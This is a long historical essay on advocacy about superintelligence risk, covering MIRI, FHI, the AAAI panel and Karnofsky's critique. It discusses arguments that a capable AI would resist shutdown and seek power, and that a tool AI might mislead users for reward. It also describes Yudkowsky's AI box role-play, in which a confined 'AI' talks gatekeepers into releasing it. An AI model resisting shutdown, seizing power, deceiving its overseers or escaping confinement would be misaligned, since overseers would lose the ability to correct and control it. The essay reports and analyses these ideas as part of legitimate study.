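# Organised advocacy on superintelligence and its influence on public debate, 2000 to 2026

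## Superintelligence, and what it means to influence a debate

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. None has been built, but from the middle of the twentieth century a few mathematicians and philosophers argued that one eventually would be. From 2000 onward, institutes, conferences and campaign groups organised around the worry that it could be catastrophic. They use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. These advocates share that worry but often agree on little else. By 2026 AI companies, governments and voters were arguing about the subject, though it is not obvious how much of this debate the advocates caused.

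Definitions of superintelligence differ on borderline cases, which matters when somebody polls voters about it or writes it into law. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), set the threshold at a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, published a call to prohibit superintelligence. Its preamble, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, refers to systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses "most" instead. An AI that beat everyone at most tasks but failed badly at a few would be a superintelligence only under the press release's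 wording.

### Good's argument

The classic reason to expect such a machine comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. Turing had remarked in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers and that people should expect them to take control, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Good supplied a mechanism, first in 1959 and then more fully in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It runs as follows:

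1. Define an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so capability rises very fast. Many later writers preferred "singularity", meaning the moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. According to Chalmers, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced that term in 1983.

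Good was mostly optimistic about the prospect. The paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. It adds that the machine is the last invention humanity needs to make only if it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. The documentary maker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paper tend to drop this proviso. Barrat also found a biographical note from 1998 in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" in the opening line should read "extinction".

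The four steps assume that somebody builds the first ultraintelligent machine. Good argued that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for about twice the money. Chalmers divided this path into three premises: there will be human-level AI, it will lead to AI above human level, and that will lead to superintelligence. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which are things that stop intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers listed disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A person can therefore accept all of Good's reasoning and still think that people could stop the explosion by deciding to, which is roughly the view of present-day supporters of a ban.

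The last premise is the easiest to doubt. If each machine designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, capability rises more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. But if the easy improvements come first and the gains halve each time (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), capability keeps rising but never gets much more than a fifth above where it started. Advocates knew about this problem early. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) described diminishing returns as a pressure working against the feedback loop, and gave reasons for expecting the feedback to be stronger, among them that humans are probably nowhere near the upper limit of intelligence. Which pressure is stronger depends on facts about AI research that Good's argument does not contain. The argument also gives no dates, though Good himself expected an ultraintelligent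 machine by 2000.

### The case for danger

A machine could be vastly capable and harmless, so the advocates need further claims to argue that capability could lead to catastrophe. They hold that a capable system will not necessarily have good goals, that most goals give a system a reason to gain resources and resist shutdown, and that the first serious failure might be irreversible.

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book later brought these ideas to a wide readership, wrote the standard version of the point about goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on the final goal it could have. He called this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. A highly intelligent system could have counting the grains of sand on an island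 as its only final goal.

The thesis covers only what is possible, not what companies are likely to build, so advocates add an observation about how AI is made. A training process sets the billions of numerical weights in a modern system, and engineers do not write goals into it line by line. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), nobody can adjust those weights by hand to give the system a particular goal. Making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend is known as alignment, and the paper says companies are not on track to solve this problem in time.

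The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the mismatch would be anywhere near large enough to matter. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he describes asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, and the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is fair evidence that language models can interpret instructions as people intend them, which makes it seem less likely that a machine would take a badly worded order literally. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, since answering a question about an action is different from having the chance to take it. Bostrom's thesis also already allows for a machine that understands morality perfectly well and has other aims.

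Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that agents with different goals would have similar reasons to resist shutdown and acquire resources. An agent can usually do more towards a future goal if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. For similar reasons, it should try to keep its goals from changing. Yudkowsky and colleagues applied the same logic to energy and materials, arguing that an AI might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. On this account, the danger comes from indifference and does not require hatred or rebellion.

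Thorstad separates this reasoning into three claims: that power would help agents with many different goals, that many agents would therefore pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Hardly anyone disputes that power is useful, but the advocates need the much stronger third claim. Money is useful to almost everybody, yet few people rob banks, because most people also care about the law and about others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that the usefulness of self-preservation leads to resistance to shutdown only with substantial extra assumptions. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that artificial agents would pursue power, though it may predict little about most of them. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute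 power, which is the case that worries the advocates.

Thorstad's distinction seems right, and it makes the dispute about power depend on the earlier one about goals. An AI that cares enough about people will leave them in charge even when power would be useful to it. The questions are then how well training instils that care, and whether anyone would notice if training had failed.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) in 2000, argued in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) that engineers cannot count on learning to align AI by trial and error, as they ordinarily would. In his view, alignment has to work on the "first critical try", though he did not call it impossible given a century and unlimited retries. Joe Carlsmith's *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) ties the phrase to the first moment at which an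 AI, or several AIs acting together, could disempower humanity if they tried. Until then, people are safe partly because an attempt would fail, but afterwards their safety depends entirely on the AIs' motives.

Carlsmith also points out that people can learn from failures short of extinction, for instance by catching a weaker system trying to seize power, and that engineers landed on the moon at the first attempt after much practice in safer conditions. It may also be possible to keep power spread widely enough that no single AI ever reaches the critical position. The argument continued in 2026 in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, where his defenders replied that people do learn something from weaker systems, but that the question is whether they learn enough. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of what researchers learn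 about a system that cannot overpower them will still hold for one that can, and nobody has a good way to measure this.

### Remedies that get in each other's way

People who accept all of this can still favour opposite courses of action. The earliest plan was to build a safe superintelligence before anyone built an unsafe one. According to MIRI's own history, its founders set out in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and turned to alignment within about three years. In 2010 Yudkowsky and colleagues were still promoting "Friendly AI", a system whose benevolent motives would survive self-improvement. They thought a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantage it offered.

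Some advocates take the more modest approach of funding alignment research and hoping that whoever builds superintelligence uses the results. Others want regulation, which would let companies keep developing AI subject to licences, tests or duties to report. A pause would halt work on the most capable systems for a limited time so that research and law can catch up. A prohibition has no end date and lasts until its supporters' conditions are met, which in the 2025 statement are broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In practice, it is not always clear which label applies. Hardin quotes Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed that statement, as denying that it is a ban "in the usual sense".

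These positions differ in more than their degree of caution, and some are incompatible. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about four times that many. Any company trying to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else does would therefore break the law at an early stage.

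The treaty would also stop much research. Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer would need only about an eightieth as much after four years. A limit on computing alone would soon fail, so the treaty also restricts work on algorithms. It rules out a plan favoured inside some AI companies to build AI good enough to do alignment research itself, which Scher and colleagues call an irresponsible gamble. They also distrust licensing, because it depends on regulators recognising a safe system, and they think nobody can do that.

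Supporters of the other remedies can reply that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and that their proposed treaty needs a political will that they admit does not exist. People who think it never will exist may reasonably prefer that careful developers stay at the front, while people who think it could exist will regard those developers as more competitors in the race. MIRI has held both positions and now wants all AI development to stop until alignment is solved. Some advocates therefore see the founding of a safety-minded AI company as a success and others see it as a disaster, so anyone who claims that the movement "succeeded" has to specify which remedy they mean.

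### Four kinds of influence

Success can also mean different things depending on what changed. The easiest change to see is in attention, meaning whether people think and talk about superintelligence at all. Counts of news stories, web searches and mentions in parliament can show this. Polls can also measure salience, which is how high people rank an issue among important problems, rather than whether it worries them when a pollster brings it up. A rise in attention is stronger evidence of the advocates' influence if it follows something they did in a month when no company had released anything impressive.

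Influence on beliefs is a separate matter, since people can hear a great deal about an idea and reject it. The best test is an experiment that randomly assigns people to read either the advocates' argument or something else, then compares what the two groups say they believe. Famous names on an open letter are much weaker evidence, because they show what the signatories think but not whether the advocates persuaded them. A signatory may have held the view for twenty years or formed it after using a chatbot.

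Lawmaking usually leaves records, such as early drafts, testimony and officials' own accounts, that can show whether a clause came from an advocate's proposal. The law's subject also matters, because a legislature can regulate AI, for example to protect children from chatbots, without having any view on superintelligence.

The advocates may also have affected who builds AI and how, by influencing who founded the companies, who funded and staffed them, and which safety rules they adopted. Evidence for this could come from grant records, career histories and what founders wrote at the time. This influence can run against the advocates' wishes, because a person persuaded that superintelligence is coming may decide to build it. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, yet he owns a company competing to develop it. Scher and colleagues report that Musk has indicated he takes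 part because he believes the race would happen even without him.

Progress in AI is the main rival explanation for all four. A machine that can write essays and software attracts press coverage without any advocacy. It also gives people a direct reason to change their minds about what AI can do, gives legislators companies and harms to regulate, and draws in money and engineers. The advocates concede much of this. In its history, MIRI credits the success of ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, with starting a much wider discussion of extinction risk.

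Even with that concession, advocates may still have influenced the debate. People could have responded to ChatGPT by arguing only about homework and jobs, and two decades of writing about extinction may be part of the reason some of them argued about that too. If advocates also helped to create the companies that produced the progress, then they are partly responsible for its effect on the debate.

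In an invented example, 40% of adults say in January that they worry about humans losing control of AI. In March a campaign group publishes an open letter with famous signatories, and a week later a company releases an impressively capable model. In May the figure is 52%. The polls alone cannot show how much of the 12-point rise is due to the letter and how much to the model, though the group is likely to claim all of it. A survey taken in the week between the two events would help, as would a comparison with a country where people could use the model but the press ignored the letter. If an experiment found that reading about the letter raised worry by three points, and one adult in ten had read about it, its direct effect on the national figure would be about 0.3 points. The experiment would miss any indirect effect, which could be larger if reporters who had read the letter went on to describe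 the new model in its terms.

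## 2000 to 2012: the Singularity Institute, its summits and the first sceptics

Progress in AI explains very little of what organised advocacy achieved in its first dozen years. Researchers were openly disappointed with the pace of their field, and no product on sale resembled a thinking machine. Anyone who worried about superintelligence in 2005 had probably got the idea from a book, a film or another person. The advocates' influence is harder to separate from that of science fiction and of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose popular books looked forward to a singularity in about 2045.

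### From building to warning

The Singularity Institute grew out of email lists. In the 1990s transhumanists, who hope to use technology to radically extend human lives and abilities, met on a list called the Extropians. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both belonged to it. In *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Ough (2025) describes Yudkowsky as a brilliant and disagreeable young autodidact who often corresponded with Bostrom. Yudkowsky started his own list in March 1999. On 1 January 2000 he posted a document called "The Plan to Singularity" to three lists, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. That July he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins.

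The founders meant to build a superintelligence themselves. When the institute received tax-exempt status in April 2001, they announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the singularity (Foresight Institute, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*). That summer they began work on Flare, a programming language for AI, but abandoned it in 2003.

Yudkowsky's change of mind was less tidy than MIRI's own history suggests. The institute used the word "Friendly" from the start. Its tax filings gave its purpose as creating "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", and in June 2001 Yudkowsky published a long document on how to design one. Some time between 2000 and 2003, however, he gave up the assumption that a superintelligence would follow human morality in any case. Anyone who assumes this has good reason to hurry, since delay only postpones the benefits.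 Without that assumption, a project that succeeds before anyone knows how to give an AI good goals is a disaster, even if the people running it mean well. Yudkowsky (2008) later criticised his younger self harshly in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

The organisation changed more slowly than its founder, Yudkowsky. In 2007 it made Ben Goertzel its director of research, and the next year it supported the launch of OpenCog, his project to build a general AI. Yudkowsky later listed Goertzel among several people who had written that pursuing Friendly AI was silly. For a few years, the institute warned people not to build AI without a theory of friendliness while helping to fund an AI project whose leader thought the theory unnecessary.

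Yudkowsky also tried to show that locking up a dangerous AI would not work. In his AI box experiment, he played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who decided whether to let it out. He talked his way out twice in 2002 and again in 2005. He kept the conversations secret, so nobody else can judge how he did it, and three volunteers is a very small sample. The experiments still became a popular story among supporters and gave them an answer to an objection that nearly every newcomer raised.

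### Peter Thiel and the Singularity Summits

In April 2003 Yudkowsky told one of the mailing lists that the institute needed an executive director and some bright programmers. It found a director, Tyler Emerson, in 2004. In February 2005 it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, where money and programmers were easier to find. Peter Thiel, an investor who had co-founded PayPal, offered that winter to match other people's donations up to $100,000, and he joined the institute's board of advisors in February 2006. This was a large sum for the institute, whose budget was still only about $541,000 in 2009.

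The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University in May 2006. The institute launched the series with Kurzweil and held a Summit every year until 2012, in either the Bay Area or New York. Besides AI, the talks covered robotics, brain-computer interfaces and regenerative medicine. Kurzweil, Thiel and Yudkowsky all spoke at Summits, but most speakers had no connection with the institute and talked about whatever interested them. *The Singularity Wars*, a supporter's account from 2013, describes the event as the institute's main publicity device. Well-known speakers lent the institute some respectability, whether or not they shared its views.

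Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean accelerating technological change, which he mostly welcomed, while Yudkowsky meant an intelligence explosion that would go badly by default. At least some journalists missed the difference. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer recalls that a 2008 conversation with Yudkowsky went badly because he had mistaken Yudkowsky for a disciple of Kurzweil. If a professional science writer could make that mistake, many people in the audience at the Singularity Institute's Summits probably made it too. The Summits may therefore have done more to popularise the term "singularity" than to spread Yudkowsky's warning.

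The summits did bring useful people into contact with the institute, regardless of what the wider audience learned from them. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who became one of the institute's donors, told Holden Karnofsky that the Summit was a valuable place to discuss and spread these ideas (GiveWell, 2011). DeepMind's founders met Thiel, an early investor in their company, through the 2010 Summit.

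In December 2012 Singularity University, a training organisation that Kurzweil had helped to found in 2008, announced that it was buying the Summit and the "Singularity" brand. By then the university and the Singularity Institute had little in common apart from that word, and the institute's supporters regarded the Summit as a distraction. One supporter, commenting under *The Singularity Wars*, was delighted by the sale, having found it bizarre to give stage time to people who did not really agree with the institute.

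### Blogs, fan fiction and an argument about speed

The institute also recruited through writing on rationality. In the same 2003 message, Yudkowsky mentioned plans for a book on the subject as a way to attract talent. He got a better opportunity in November 2006, when the economist Robin Hanson and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford started Overcoming Bias, a group blog about errors in human thinking. Yudkowsky posted there until February 2009, when he set up his own community site, LessWrong. By April 2009 he had finished the Sequences, a very long series of essays on reasoning, morality and AI.

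An insider explained in *The Singularity Wars* that writing directly about future technology had brought in too few people who could think about it sensibly. Yudkowsky therefore set out to gather people who cared about thinking well, and then brought them back to AI. From 2009 the institute invited promising readers, many of whom had first come across it on LessWrong, to be visiting fellows for several weeks.

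In February 2010 Yudkowsky began to publish *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel-length fan fiction in which Harry applies the scientific method to magic. It drew readers who would not have read an essay on AI. The institute later surveyed its supporters and found that at least four of its major donors in 2013 had discovered it through the story.

Four large donors mattered a great deal to an organisation of this size. The evidence for the blogs' influence is weaker, because it consists mostly of insiders' recollections and some supporters had arrived without them. Edwin Evans, who joined Tallinn in offering to match up to $125,000 in donations in the winter of 2010 to 2011, had come through the earlier writings on AI. *The Singularity Wars* was written by someone who had found the institute by chance in 2005 and assumed that others would do the same. After hearing from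 insiders, the writer conceded that the rationality writing had done "a much better job" of bringing in good people, but considered it a poor strategy, though a successful tactic, because it took up so much of Yudkowsky's time. In 2012 the institute spun off the training side as the Center for Applied Rationality.

Overcoming Bias also hosted an early debate about the intelligence explosion. In November and December 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over whether a single AI project could leap ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a fairly small difference in brain design had given humans an enormous advantage over chimpanzees, and an AI able to improve its own design might pass through a similar change in weeks or even hours. Hanson thought economic history was a better guide. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, but the gains came from many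 separate innovations that people copied and traded, so no single village or factory came to dominate the world. Their disagreement was about whether intelligence depends on a few deep insights that one team could keep to itself or on a large stock of knowledge built up by many people. If Hanson was right, no single AI would be able to take over, and people would have time to correct mistakes.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

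Bostrom brought the same concerns to Oxford University. In 2005 James Martin, a computing entrepreneur and futurist, gave the university more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it paid for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to FHI legend, the university had seated Bostrom next to Martin at a dinner for donors, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

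The money was enough for a few people for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report (Sandberg, 2024), puts the first grant and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or roughly £200,000 a year. Bostrom spared his staff from teaching, but they still had to win grants and publish papers that other academics would recognise. Much of the early work concerned the ethics of human enhancement, partly because the European Union was funding research on it. In about its first 20 months, FHI produced 40 journal papers and five books.

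AI was still one topic among several at a conference on global catastrophic risks that FHI held in 2008, where Yudkowsky spoke. The following year Bostrom began a book on existential risk, but its chapter on AI grew into a separate book. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011 and hired two technical researchers on AI safety over the next two years. Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Singularity Institute's executive director in November 2011, considered the two groups complementary because Oxford gave the subject credibility and the Singularity Institute could try things that a university would not.

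Sandberg credits FHI's staff with turning existential risk into a subject of systematic study and helping to make AI safety respectable by publishing at AI conferences. He also notes that an FHI administrator became the founding director of a sister centre at Cambridge, that an AI governance programme begun in 2017 became an independent organisation four years later, and that FHI researchers addressed the British Parliament and the United Nations. He warns that his account is not unbiased and that outsiders did most of the work to build several of these fields. The careers of former staff are firmer evidence of FHI's influence. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough names Jan Leike, who worked at FHI and later helped to develop the technique of training language models on human feedback. Every major developer now uses it.

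FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. FHI never spent a large part of it, because in 2020 the faculty stopped it from hiring or raising money. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Staff invented a unit of administrative effort, the Oxford, equal to the 308 emails they had needed to obtain one small grant that the funder and the university had already approved.

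Ough's interviews suggest the fault was shared. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that in his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". In August 2021 Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned with a letter criticising Bostrom for delegating badly and putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter reached the faculty. In January 2023 a 1996 email to the Extropians surfaced in which Bostrom claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. Bostrom apologised and repudiated the email. The university suspended him and investigated, and in August it told him it did not consider him a racist and thought the apology sincere.

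Late that year the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Ough that the university cited a lack of administrative capacity and denied any link with the email. Most of what outsiders know comes from FHI's side, since the university answered Ough's questions with a short general statement. Bureaucracy alone does not seem to explain the closure, though, because the Global Priorities Institute, a comparable but more conventional group in the same faculty, outlived FHI.

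### The AAAI panel

Most AI researchers in these years ignored the advocates. The field's first considered response came in 2008, when Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. Its terms of reference, which AAAI still publishes, cite Good on the intelligence explosion and Vinge on the singularity, and include responding to fears that people might lose control of machines. The 25 members were well-known academics and industry researchers, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Barbara Grosz, Tom Mitchell and Margaret Boden, and none were from the Singularity Institute or FHI.

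After several months of discussion by email and phone, 19 members of a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman (2009) summarised the results that August in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The panel felt "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and large-scale loss of control over AI. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists were comfortable, and steering attention towards nearer problems such as privacy, criminal uses of AI and legal liability.

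Horvitz and Selman give little of the reasoning behind the scepticism. They note that biologists in 1975 had faced a sudden new power to alter genes, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that its own researchers found a bit slow. They also thought that futurists and novelists focused on utopia and catastrophe and overlooked everything in between. Slow progress is a fair reason to expect a long wait, but a weaker reason to doubt Good's argument, which concerns what happens once machines can do AI research. Their summary contains no step-by-step rebuttal of that argument. The panel's verdict is therefore good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it does little to show whether they were right.

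The panel was also more open than its headline finding suggests. Some members wanted further research to define an intelligence explosion properly and estimate how likely one was. Members generally agreed that researchers should find better ways to verify how complex systems will behave, which was close to what the Singularity Institute was asking for. The institute came closest to a technical reply in its 2010 paper on catastrophic risks, which gave reasons to expect self-improvement to outpace diminishing returns.

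The AAAI panel's attempt to reassure people did not work as planned. The press coverage listed on AAAI's page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* includes a July 2009 New York Times article headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man". That December, the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, mentioned Yudkowsky and Friendly AI for the first time. Its three and a half pages on the risks of AI probably reached more future researchers than the panel did.

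### Karnofsky's critique

The most thorough early criticism came from Holden Karnofsky, who took the danger seriously. He had co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities on the evidence that they work, and its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. In a blog post, GiveWell (2010) acknowledged "enormous risks and upsides" from AI but did not think the institute was a strong place to give. Karnofsky kept investigating and interviewed the institute's staff. The interview notes, Karnofsky (2011), begin with a plan for a panel of experts to sort out the academic literature on subjects far from superintelligence, such as diet and nutrition.

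In May 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would see it. The first half made three main objections to the argument for the institute's work.

1. A "Friendly" superintelligence would itself be extremely dangerous. Even if a hundred experts had checked the proof that its goals were safe, Karnofsky put the chance of a catastrophic result above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.
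2. The institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Google Maps works out the best route and displays it. An agent would work out the best route and then drive there. Karnofsky expected advanced AI to be able to run as a tool, as nearly all software could, and thought this much safer.
3. The institute's scenario was too specific. Other technology might change the world so much before a superintelligence arrived that today's theories of friendliness would be useless. Karnofsky compared the work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

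Karnofsky concluded that the institute would most likely have no effect, and that if it did affect the risk of extinction, it would increase that risk.

In the second half, Karnofsky asked whether the institute was worth backing. He found few impressive endorsements, and its two most famous supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, seemed from their Summit talks to disagree with it. It published little research and seldom set itself goals that an outsider could check. Its staff believed that they were unusually rational, but had not achieved things that would demonstrate it. In 2009 a former contractor had stolen $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to save their money for better organisations in future.

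Many supporters had told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation because the stakes were so high. He rejected this reasoning as a form of "Pascal's Mugging", in which somebody demands your wallet by promising a reward so vast that its improbability ceases to matter. The institute's leaders also rejected it, and argued that the probability was not tiny. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought this was his main disagreement with most of the institute's supporters.

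Yudkowsky answered the second objection in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He argued that a tool's safety depends on telling the user about the best plan, which is harder than it sounds. If the machine recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, no human can check the claim, so the user has to trust it. If its programmers reward it for explanations that lead to good results, it may mislead the user whenever doing so gets better results. He concluded that building a tool would therefore take much the same expertise as building a Friendly agent. Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that most software only makes suggestions. Factory robots, trading programs and the stability control in a car all act without asking, because waiting for a human is too slow or too expensive.

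Muehlhauser added that agents would be so useful that somebody would build one. Even if the first six teams were careful enough to stop at tools, the seventh might not be. This seems the strongest part of the reply. A systems administrator commenting on the critique supported it from experience, saying that once a program answered a question reliably, he routinely gave it the power to act on the answer. Karnofsky had anticipated the point, arguing that people reckless enough to build an agent for the sake of power would be unlikely to stop and use a theory of friendliness. The institute also had little answer to the first objection. Muehlhauser agreed that Friendly AI was very hard and claimed only that the research would reduce the risk. That left the problem of the "first critical try", which Yudkowsky later made central to his own case.

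The institute largely accepted the criticism of its competence. Muehlhauser had read a draft of the critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, and agreed with most of its complaints about the institute's past record. He wrote in the comments that several people now checked the bank accounts and that the institute now had a donor database and a strategic plan. When he phoned its advisers after taking over, most of them said nobody there had ever asked them for advice before. Another insider recalled that the institute had scored its visiting fellows on their popularity on LessWrong and their conference papers, with no points for improving the organisation. Yudkowsky wrote that he had always known he lacked the ability to run the institute, and that the people he hoped would run it had not managed to either.

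The institute said it had put movement-building ahead of research because it had neither the money nor the people for a proper research team. In the discussion under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, an insider said the board had made the theft public even though it expected donors to punish the institute for doing so, partly because many charities stay silent and leave the thief free to rob the next one.

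In the same discussion, Muehlhauser explained why the institute did not ask governments to ban dangerous AI research. He wrote that nuclear weapons need rare materials that inspectors can track, whereas AI research needs only a few computers, and that nobody can tell dangerous code from harmless code by looking at it. MIRI now campaigns for such a ban, and its draft treaty relies on the fact that training the most capable models takes far more than a few computers.

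Karnofsky was not persuaded at the time, though he later changed his mind about much of this and became one of the most important funders of work on AI risk. The institute's reforms cannot simply be credited to his critique, since Muehlhauser dated the faster improvements to September 2011, eight months before it appeared. The critique probably made the case for reform public and committed the institute's leaders to it in front of their donors.

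### A new name

On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It had sold the word "Singularity" along with the Summit. The new name also avoided "artificial intelligence", a phrase that had been embarrassing in the software industry since the disappointments of the early 1990s.

The institute's work changed along with its name. MIRI's new mission statement listed research first, followed by raising awareness and giving advice. It listed building a superintelligence last, qualified by "as necessary", although Yudkowsky and the Atkinses had founded the institute for that purpose. In November 2012 the institute had held its first workshop on logic and probability, where mathematicians studied how an AI might reason reliably about itself. Its media director left in January 2013. In October 2013 Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that his next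 job was to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) published. Muehlhauser still ran small outreach experiments, but MIRI did not return to serious campaigning until 2023.

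## 2012 to 2017: a book, two conferences and the first support from AI researchers

While MIRI turned to mathematics, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates began to warn the public about superintelligence. Their fame let them reach audiences that no blog or Summit had reached. In 2015 thousands of people, including many leading AI researchers, signed a letter that the advocates had helped to write, though they had to agree to very little to sign it.

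### The Cambridge centre

In the summer of 2011 the philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, who thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls that he had heard of the intelligence explosion before, but never from anyone who found it so urgent, let alone someone with a solid record in software. Price was about to take up a chair at Cambridge, where he already knew Martin Rees, a cosmologist who had long warned about dangerous technology. He introduced Tallinn to Rees, and in November 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

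Price was less gloomy than Tallinn but saw no good reason to feel safe. He argued that human intelligence developed under tight biological limits, since the skull has to fit through the birth canal and the brain has to run on very little energy. People dominate other species because of that intelligence, and machines need not share its limits. Price therefore thought that anyone who expects machines to get stuck below the human level should be able to name a step that biology managed and a machine could not. He conceded that biology might happen to have reached some maximum, or that people might never work out how the brain produces intelligence. His argument makes superintelligence seem possible but gives little idea of when to expect it.

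The founders announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding, according to *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, a post from the following year. Tallinn paid to get it started, and FHI lent it a part-time manager. By the time of the post, its advisory board included Hawking and David Chalmers, so Hawking had joined an advocates' organisation before he gave any of his best-known warnings about AI. Musk was on the board by September 2014, according to the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014).

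### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in the summer of 2014. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review for the journal Futures, called it by far the best work on the subject, which until then had been covered mostly in conference papers, edited collections and books by journalists. Bostrom first considers several routes to superintelligence, including copying human brains in software and genetically enhancing people, and defends AI as the most plausible. He then argues that catastrophe is the default outcome, and spends much of the rest of the book looking for ways to prevent it. In his view, most of the obvious ones, such as building an AI that only answers questions, are more dangerous than they look.

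Bostrom also restated Good's feedback loop as a formula, in which a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it further ("recalcitrance"). At first, human developers supply nearly all the effort. Beyond a "crossover point", the system supplies most of it, so every gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain. If the difficulty stays the same, growth from then on is exponential. If the difficulty rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is linear.

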